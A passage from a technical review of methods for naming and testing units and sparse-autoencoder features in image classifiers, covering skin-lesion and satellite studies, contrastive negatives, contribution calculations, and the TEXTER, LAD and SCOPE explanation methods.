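The medical study is much smaller. Bouanani and colleagues trained an SAE on WhyLesion-CLIP, an image-text model for close-up photographs of skin, and labelled 64 of its features using 16 pairs of images for each. The original list contained only eight diagnoses. GPT-5.2 wrote additional phrases, because InternVL3's were too general to be of medical use. The scores are simulation correlations computed with a second skin model, DermLIP. They are in per cent, with standard errors between 2.2 and 2.9 points:

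| Method | Eight diagnoses | With phrases from active images | With phrases from active and contrastive images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | 21.5 | 22.8 | 22.9 |
| SemanticLens | 18.3 | 16.0 | 20.0 |
| Full projection | 12.2 | 18.1 | 21.6 |
| Half-strength projection | 16.7 | 21.6 | 25.3 |
| Linear Explanations | 14.0 | 12.9 | 18.5 |

Half-strength projection with contrastive phrases has the highest score, 2.4 points above CLIP-Dissect. If the two results were independent, the standard error of this difference would be about 3.2 points, so the lead could easily be due to chance. The methods labelled the same 64 features, so a feature-by-feature comparison might be more precise. Half strength was also the best of the ten strengths the researchers tried with these phrases, which slightly inflates its score.

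Full projection failed because the pairs were too similar. The average cosine similarity between active and contrastive images was 0.96. For a pair with exactly this similarity, p = 0.96n + 0.28r, where r has length 1 and is perpendicular to n, because 0.96² + 0.28² = 1. Projection shrinks the first part and leaves the second alone:

v(γ) = 0.96(1 − γ)n + 0.28r.

| Strength γ | Shared part | Distinct part | Length of v | Angle to the original vector |
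|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 0.28 | 1.00 | 0° |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.56 | 14° |
| 1 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 74° |

Full projection leaves 28% of the vector's length and half strength leaves 56%. Shortening the vector would not by itself change how it ranks phrases, so the damage comes from the change of direction. After full projection, the vector contains only the difference between two nearly identical pictures. That difference may include the concept, but it also includes lighting, zoom and a stray hair. At half strength, enough of the shared part remains to keep the vector close to a description of the lesion.

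At this similarity, full projection (p − 0.96n) and subtraction (p − n) give nearly the same vector, with a cosine similarity of 0.99. On ResNet-50, subtracting the average contrastive vector from the average active one gave a DMA of only 28.4%, about the same as SemanticLens without negatives. The advantage of projection over subtraction therefore depends on less similar pairs.

The list of candidate labels also affects the results. When it contained only the eight diagnoses, every strength of projection scored slightly or clearly below SemanticLens. If a lesion and its contrastive example share a diagnosis, projection removes what the diagnosis name describes, but descriptive phrases can still match what remains. For a feature that responded to streaks along the nail, several methods chose the label "trichoscopic close-up", which describes how the pictures were taken. The contrastive examples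 were also close-ups, and only projection selected "longitudinal nail streaks".

Satellite tiles may cause the same problem as lesions, since their vectors are probably similar too. The analyst can measure the similarity of her pairs before she chooses a strength. She could also try mean-centring first. Suppose two tiles have a similarity of 0.96, and a component that all tiles share accounts for 0.90 of it. Subtracting this component leaves two remainders with squared length 0.10 and dot product 0.06, so their similarity is 0.6. Full projection would then leave 80% of the remainder's length, whereas without centring it would leave 28% of the original vector's length. These figures are only a worked example, and the skin-lesion study did not test centring, but it would take very little effort to try.

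### Do similar negatives help or hurt?

The two studies seem to disagree. On BigEarthNet, GPT-4.1 scored more than five points lower with nearest-neighbour negatives than with no negatives. InternVL3 also wrote descriptions from two groups of images, but there similar negatives improved the simulation correlation for all but one of the model versions tested, by more than 18% for one of the largest. The difference between writing labels and projecting vectors therefore doesn't fully explain the disagreement.

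| | Meissen and colleagues | Bouanani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Active images | random draw from the better part of the active range | the most active |
| Search starts from | the active image's vector, moved to a low activation | the active image's vector |
| Search takes place in | the target model's vectors or SAE features | CLIP's vectors |
| Required activation of the image found | none in the published formula | below the unit's average |
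| Use | a language model reads both groups | a language model reads both groups, or projection |
| Alternatives tested | no negatives, random negatives, counterfactuals | no negatives |
| Test | yes-or-no answers on active and inactive images | generated pictures, or correlation over held-out images |

The missing activation condition could explain much of the result. Meissen and colleagues first compute the vector that the tile would have if the feature were weaker, and then find the real tile closest to it. The published formula does not require the feature to be inactive on this real tile. If a feature accounts for only a small part of a tile's vector, weakening it barely moves the vector, and the closest real tile may well show another greenhouse. GPT-4.1 would then be given greenhouses in both groups and told to name the pattern found in only one. Bouanani and colleagues exclude such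 images by requiring below-average activation.

Meissen and colleagues offer another explanation, which is that real images rarely differ only in the target concept. A greenhouse tile's nearest inactive neighbour may lack a greenhouse but also have a different crop, season and road. A language model that looks for the most noticeable difference could choose any of these. Projection is less vulnerable because it averages over 30 pairs, so differences that vary from pair to pair partly cancel out.

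SLQ mostly tests whether a label separates active tiles from ordinary inactive ones, and a broad label can do this very well. Suppose a channel responds to greenhouses, and a judge finds "large bright roofs" in all greenhouse and warehouse tiles, but "greenhouses" in 85% of the greenhouse tiles and 15% of the warehouse tiles. If 4 of 100 random inactive tiles show warehouses, "large bright roofs" is 98% accurate on a balanced test and "greenhouses" is 92% accurate. If all 100 inactive tiles show warehouses, "large bright roofs" drops to 50% and "greenhouses" to 85%. Similar negatives are supposed to produce the more specific label, but the test with random inactive tiles would give that label the lower score.

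Gu and colleagues provide a partial check, because they chose test pairs that were more alike than 99% of random pairs but differed strongly in the feature's activation. Inactive images that had not been selected for similarity still helped with these fine distinctions. In the smaller test on birds, they raised the accuracy of written labels from 62.9% to 67.3%, where guessing gives 50%. The study did not test nearest-neighbour negatives, which might have helped even more.

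The missing condition is the easiest of the three explanations to check, and it could explain why using nearest neighbours as negatives did worse than using no negatives. The choice of test more naturally explains why random negatives beat similar ones. Both explanations could be true, and neither study varied either factor.

### An experiment that would decide

The experiment should keep the units and active tiles fixed and change only the negatives. The 512 BigEarthNet features would be suitable units. A language model would label 200 of them four times, once each with no negatives, random inactive tiles, nearest neighbours chosen by the published formula, and nearest neighbours whose activation is exactly zero. Projection could use the last two sets of negatives with a fixed list of phrases.

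Each label then needs two tests on tiles from other regions, one with random inactive tiles and one with inactive tiles that resemble the active ones. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does something similar for language models. Its harder negatives are texts that do not activate the feature but do activate another feature with a similar decoder vector. It draws examples from every quarter of the activation range as well as the top, and has two language models judge each other's descriptions.

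If the missing zero-activation condition caused the poor result, nearest neighbours with zero activation should do clearly better than unrestricted ones on both tests. If the test itself caused it, the zero-activation neighbours should do worse than random negatives on the first test and better on the second. If they do worse than random negatives on both, similar negatives are a poor choice for describing satellite tiles, however well they work for photographs.

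Two hundred features should be enough. If scores have a standard deviation of 15 points across features, and two kinds of negatives give scores that correlate at 0.45, as random negatives and counterfactuals did for faces, the difference between them has a standard deviation of 15 × √(2 × 0.55) ≈ 15.7 points per feature. The mean difference over 200 features then has a standard error of 1.1 points. The gap between random and nearest-neighbour negatives on BigEarthNet was much larger, at almost 8 points. With 100 tiles of each kind and two judges, the 800 written labels would require 480,000 yes-or-no answers, roughly as many as five of the settings in the original study.

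The satellite evidence so far favours using random inactive tiles as negatives and choosing from a broad range of active tiles. If the analyst's channel is active on 400 tiles, she can check the top ten for cloud, glint and scene edges, then draw 24 from the top 200, with no more than two from any one place. Taking the inactive tiles from the same places would keep the local landscape from being mistaken for the concept, though none of these studies tried this on satellite images.

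She can also write a second label using similar tiles where the unit is inactive, then keep whichever label scores better on held-out regions. On faces, random negatives and counterfactuals often succeeded for different features. Taking the better label for each feature raised the average to 72.1%, compared with 65.9% and 67.2% for the two methods alone. That figure is too optimistic because the same scores were used to choose the labels and to evaluate them, so she should keep a third set of regions for the final test.

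## From a named unit to an explained prediction

Suppose the label "greenhouses" passes every test on held-out regions, and the analyst wants to know why the network classified one tile with greenhouses as "cropland". The answer depends on how much the later layers use the channel with that label.

### What a unit contributes to a score

In many networks, the last step is linear. It computes the score of a class from the channels' activations aⱼ as

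score = β + Σⱼ uⱼ · aⱼ,

where uⱼ is the weight that links channel j to the class and β is a constant. Channel j therefore contributes uⱼ · aⱼ. If the greenhouse channel has an activation of 3.0 and a weight of 0.02 for "cropland", it contributes 0.06 to a score of, say, 5.0. The label is correct, but greenhouses account for about 1% of the score.

SAE features work the same way. With the reconstruction ê = Vz + c of the activation vector e,

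score = (β + u · c) + Σⱼ (u · vⱼ) · zⱼ + u · (e − ê).

Feature j contributes its activation zⱼ times u · vⱼ. The last term is the part of the score that the SAE fails to reconstruct. An explanation that lists only features omits this term, although it may be larger than any single feature's contribution.

A contribution calculated as activation times weight compares the tile with a hypothetical one on which the unit's activation is zero. This can mislead if the activation is never near zero. For example, a "bare soil" channel with an activation of 2.0 and a weight of 0.9 contributes 1.8, but if its average activation over the archive is 1.9, the channel adds only 0.9 · (2.0 − 1.9) = 0.09 more than usual. The analyst therefore has to say whether she is comparing the tile with zero activation or with the archive average.

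### Removing a unit

To remove a unit, she sets its activation to zero or to its average and reruns the later layers. If the prediction changes, it depended on the unit, given everything else the network computed for that tile. She can skip the rerun for a unit in the last layer, because removing it changes the score by exactly its contribution.

Earlier layers are harder because a unit's effect depends on the other units. For example, a later unit might have the value y = min(1, a₁ + a₂), where a₁ comes from a greenhouse channel, a₂ comes from a channel for plastic sheeting, and both are 1. Removing either channel leaves y at 1, so neither seems to matter, but removing both reduces y to 0. The slope of y doesn't show their effect either, because a small change in either channel leaves y at 1.

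*Integrated gradients* handle this case by averaging the slope along a straight line from a baseline to the actual activations:

contribution of unit j = (aⱼ − aⱼ′) × average slope of the score with respect to aⱼ,

where aⱼ′ is the baseline. With a baseline of zero, the slope of y is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so each channel gets 0.5. The two contributions add up to the full change in y. But a contribution of 0.5 does not mean that removing the channel would lower y by 0.5, so an explanation of an early layer should give both results.

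Zero can also be a value that the unit never takes on real tiles, so the later layers may react to the unusual input rather than to the missing concept. Setting the channel to zero also may not remove all the information about greenhouses. If the prediction changes when someone edits the greenhouses out of the image but not when the channel is set to zero, other channels also carry that information.

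### TEXTER: a picture of what drove the prediction

Dozens of units may contribute to one prediction. In *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025) present TEXTER, a method that merges the most important units into a single picture and then describes it. TEXTER addresses a weakness of Text2Concept, which describes the whole image instead of what drove the prediction. For one photograph that a classifier labelled "person", Text2Concept returned "sedan shape", "dashboard" and "steering wheel".

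TEXTER computes each unit's contribution to the predicted class with integrated gradients and keeps the six units that contribute most. With a linear output layer and a baseline of zero, a unit's contribution equals its weight times its activation. TEXTER then optimises an artificial image, the *concept image*, to activate the six units as strongly as possible. It passes this image through the target model and uses an affine map to convert the resulting features into CLIP's space, where it picks the three best phrases from a list of 130. A language model writes 100 of these phrases from the class name, and a multimodal model writes the other 30 from the class name and the photograph. For the "person" prediction, TEXTER returned "hairstyle", "hair" and "facial expression".

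Yamauchi and colleagues first checked whether the target model assigns concept images to the class it had predicted for the original image. A ResNet-50 did so in 92% of cases. A vision transformer did so in only 11%, but this rose to 99% when they used SAE features instead of raw units. The high rates show that the optimisation worked. They are weaker evidence for the explanation, because an image that strongly activates units favouring a class should usually be assigned to that class.

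Their main comparison measures how well the phrases match the concept images, which favours TEXTER because it chose its phrases by nearly the same criterion. When they used the original ImageNet photographs as the reference, Text2Concept matched better on all five networks. A further test is less circular. A segmentation model outlines the region that each phrase describes, and the researchers either add the region to a blank image or delete it from the photograph while they track the class score. I average their results over the five networks here:

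| Phrases | Adding regions (higher is better) | Deleting regions (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice from the list | 0.455 | 0.305 |
| Text2Concept | 0.458 | 0.308 |
| TEXTER | 0.485 | 0.275 |

TEXTER leads, but it beats random phrases by only 0.03. The random phrases come from lists written for the predicted classes, so many fit even when chosen at random.

In one example, a classifier mistook a water snake for a stick insect, and TEXTER returned "slender antennae". Yamauchi and colleagues conclude that the network took twig-like fragments in the background for limbs. TEXTER's output doesn't establish this, because the concept image shows what the units behind "stick insect" respond to in general, and TEXTER might return the same phrase for other photographs in that class. Erasing the twigs from this photograph would test the conclusion directly.

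All the experiments used everyday photographs. On satellite tiles, the affine map would have to work for artificial images unlike any tile used to fit it. The researchers recommend treating it as a warning sign when the target model misclassifies concept images.

### Fixing the words first

In *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026) use *language-anchored decomposition* (LAD), which starts with concept names and fits a direction to each. Usually, important directions are found first and then named.

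A language model proposes 25 short phrases for a class, such as "pointy ears" for a cat. The researchers then draw a small red circle on an image of that class, move it across a grid of positions, and compute CLIP's similarity between each circled image and each phrase. This gives a matrix H with one row per position and one column per phrase. The target model's activations at the same positions form a second matrix, A. With H fixed, they look for the non-negative matrix D that minimises

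‖A − HDᵀ‖².

Column dₖ of D is the direction in the target model's feature space that corresponds to phrase k. For a new image, the method keeps D fixed and finds the non-negative coefficients that best reconstruct the image's activations, so CLIP is no longer needed.

Akash and colleagues rank the concepts of an image by their share of this reconstruction. A share of the reconstruction is not a share of the class score. If the target model averages over positions and has a linear output layer, concept k contributes

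h̄ₖ · (u · dₖ),

where h̄ₖ is its average coefficient. A concept could make up much of the reconstruction while u · dₖ is close to zero or negative, so an analyst should report this product instead.

To test the concepts, the researchers insert them in order of importance and measure how well the prediction recovers, then delete them and measure how far it degrades. Higher is better for both. FACE and CRAFT are earlier methods that find directions without names:

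| Images | LAD, insertion | LAD, deletion | Best earlier method, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 0.973 | 0.902 | 0.939 (FACE) |
| Places365 scenes | 0.972 | 0.880 | 0.919 (FACE) |
| Photographs of the retina | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.863 (FACE) |
| Close-ups of skin lesions | 0.980 | 0.418 | 0.366 (CRAFT) |

The two medical experiments used BiomedCLIP, a biomedical image-text model, in place of CLIP. Akash and colleagues think the method worked well on retinas because signs of disease there occupy small, distinct areas. On skin lesions, the concept regions mostly formed a ring around the lesion. "Irregular shape" and "skin irregularity" sound like what a dermatologist would look for, but deleting their regions left most of the evidence inside the lesion untouched. The deletion score revealed this flaw, which the concept names alone would not have shown.

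LAD did not transfer to a vision transformer. Insertion reached 0.98, but deletion fell to 0.02 and the maps spread across the background. The deletion figure is hard to interpret because the transformer predicts from a separate summary vector that the deletion test leaves intact. The study includes no satellite images.

The researchers also fitted H freely instead of taking it from CLIP. Deletion on ImageNet dropped from 0.902 to 0.507, so CLIP's maps clearly lead to different directions. But this does not verify the names, and each one still needs its own test of label faithfulness. The tests use only the directions, so swapping "pointy ears" and "green eyes" after the fit would leave every score unchanged. A useful control would be to fit a cat classifier with phrases for guitars. If deletion stayed near 0.9, the meaning of the words could not be the reason for the high score.

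### Erasing words from satellite classifiers

Canizales and colleagues tested text concepts on satellite image classifiers, using EuroSAT tiles. They map a tile's features into CLIP's space, erase chosen concepts there, map the result back with a second fitted map, and rerun the output layer. Because several concepts can stand in for one another, like the two channels in y = min(1, a₁ + a₂), they search for sets of concepts. They look for minimal sets that preserve the prediction when all other concepts are erased, and minimal sets that change the prediction when they are erased themselves.

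For a VGG19 that mistook lakes for pasture, one search found more than 10,000 sufficient sets per tile on average. For most of the behaviours studied, though, ten or fewer sets were enough to cover all the images, which makes the output readable. A set labelled sufficient may not strictly be so, because the search assumes that restoring an erased concept never changes the prediction away from the original class. In a test on a ResNet18 pretrained on satellite images, this held in 71% of cases for correctly classified annual crops, but in only 53% for rivers mistaken for annual crops.

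Some of the words make little sense. When CLIP itself classified tiles as annual crops, "fairy" and "coal" were among the five explanations that applied to the most tiles. Such words could reflect a real peculiarity of the classifier or a fault in the method. For VGG19, Canizales and colleagues suspect that the maps between its features and CLIP's are at fault. In a check on photographs, mapping VGG19's features to CLIP and back raised the measured strength of "wings" from 0.003 to 0.33. One erasure method often changed VGG19's prediction even when it erased nothing. An analyst should therefore run the whole procedure once without removing anything, and stop if the prediction changes.

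### SCOPE: explaining classifiers of tissue slides

A scanned tissue slide is too large for one pass through a network, so pathology classifiers cut it into tiles. Lazard and colleagues used about 12,000 tiles per slide on average. Their classifier computes a vector xᵢ for each tile with PathGen-CLIP-L, an image-text model for pathology. It then forms a weighted average x = Σᵢ αᵢxᵢ, where the learned weights αᵢ add up to 1, and applies a linear output layer to x.

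Because x is an average of image vectors, it stays in the space that images share with text. SCOPE, their explanation method, writes it as a sum of a few phrase vectors with non-negative coefficients and a remainder r:

x = Σₜ cₜTₜ + r.

The classifier's score, here the log-odds of the class, then splits into contributions from words:

log-odds = β + Σₜ cₜ · (u · Tₜ) + u · r.

The 989 phrases come from captions of educational pathology videos. SCOPE combines the contributions across all slides of a class, and a language model turns the result into a short description.

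The seven tasks with pathologists' reference descriptions cover six organs and 11 classes. A language model scored each explanation against its reference using F1, which combines precision and recall. On a subset, its scores correlated at 0.87 with a pathologist's.

| How the method assigns concepts | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Random concepts | 0.09 |
| Similarity of each tile to all 989 phrases | 0.11 |
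| Only the 25 most similar phrases per tile | 0.31 |
| Sparse sum for each tile | 0.47 |
| Sparse sum for the whole slide (SCOPE) | 0.50 |

Similarity scores fail because many related phrases fit a tile at once. In a sparse sum, a phrase adds little if a near-duplicate has already been chosen. SCOPE's small lead over computing a sparse sum for each tile could be chance, but SCOPE takes 5.5 milliseconds per slide instead of 66.5 seconds. Its results range from 0.69 for clear-cell kidney cancer to 0.38 for cholangiocarcinoma, a cancer of the bile ducts.

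These scores measure agreement with what pathologists know about a disease, which may differ from what the classifier uses. If a classifier relied on a difference in staining between hospitals, an accurate explanation would include that difference and receive a lower score. The low score for random concepts does suggest that the language model was not simply repeating textbook descriptions.

SCOPE would suit a satellite classifier that applies a linear output layer to the embeddings of a model such as GeoRSCLIP. For a network with its own feature space, the analyst would first need an affine map between the two spaces, and the map's errors would add a second remainder.

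### An earlier study of income and liveability

Before these methods, Obadic and colleagues used concept activation vectors, built from example images instead of text, to explain their predictions of income in Paris and of liveability, a composite score of neighbourhood quality, in 13 Dutch cities. They reused the French example images, which have a resolution of 20 centimetres, for the Dutch images, which have a resolution of 1 metre. This saved them from annotating Dutch images, but a French example of "medium residential" may not look like a Dutch one.

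Pretraining the encoder to order images by outcome raised R² for income from 0.55 to 0.65 and left it at 0.49 for liveability. In the pretrained model, moving an image's features towards "vegetation" raised the predicted income most in neighbourhoods that were already rich. This effect is a sensitivity: it describes how more vegetation would change the prediction, even for an image that has none. A contribution would instead describe how much the vegetation already in the image affected the prediction. Neither shows that planting trees would raise incomes. The researchers also rescaled the sensitivities separately for each concept, so their plots cannot show whether the predictions are more sensitive to vegetation than to water.

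### A harbour, term by term

An invented example shows how labels and contributions combine. A network with a linear output layer scores a tile 6.0 for "harbour" and 5.0 for "river", its second choice. The unnamed units include the constant β.

| Units | Contribution to "harbour" | Contribution to "river" | Difference | Prediction after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "boats" | 2.5 | 0.3 | 2.2 | river |
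| "water" | 2.0 | 3.2 | −1.2 | harbour |
| "pier" | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | harbour |
| unnamed | 1.2 | 1.4 | −0.2 | harbour |
| Total | 6.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 | |

Named units supply 4.8 of the 6.0 points, or 80%. Suppose the label "water" fails its test because the unit also fires on dark roofs and shadows. The unit still contributes 2.0 points and the prediction is unchanged, but the analyst no longer knows what those points represent. Units with verified labels now supply only 2.8 points, or 47%.

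The explanation changes again when "harbour" is compared with "river". The "water" unit supplies a third of the harbour score, but it adds even more to the river score, so it doesn't explain why the network chose "harbour" over "river". Without the "boats" unit, the scores would be 3.5 for "harbour" and 4.7 for "river", and the network would predict "river". The "boats" unit is therefore why the network classifies this tile as a harbour rather than a river, and its label needs the most careful testing.

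The percentages are easy to read because every contribution is positive. When some contributions are negative, the named share can exceed 100%, so the analyst should list the positive and negative points separately.

### When plausible words hide a shortcut

A label that sounds right but is wrong hides a shortcut. For example, most harbour tiles in the training set may have come from days with strong sun glint, and the "boats" unit may respond to any bright specks on dark water. Most readers would accept the explanation "harbour, because of boats", but the network would fail on a cloudy day. If the label had been "sun glint", the same contribution of 2.5 points would have revealed the problem.

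TEXTER and LAD add to this risk because they build their lists with a language model that knows the class name. For a harbour, it will suggest masts, docks and cranes, but hardly ever glint, haze or the edge of a scene. An analyst is also more likely to question an implausible word such as "fairy" than a plausible one such as "boats". She should add possible shortcuts to the list herself, then test "boats" on tiles that separate the two explanations, such as open water with glint but no boats, and harbours under an overcast sky. She should examine the unnamed units as carefully, since they may respond to a shortcut too.

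Each explanation should include the scores of the predicted class and the runner-up, the contributions to both, and the baseline. It should divide the total into points from labels that passed their test, points from labels that failed or were untested, and points from unnamed units or a remainder. Each label should be listed with its score on held-out regions and with the image-text model and concept list used to produce the label.

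A researcher should also report whether the prediction changed when she removed the main units, one at a time and together. For units in earlier layers, she needs a control that removes the same number of randomly chosen units with similar activations. If removing the random units changes the prediction just as often, the test is no evidence that the named units in particular explain it.
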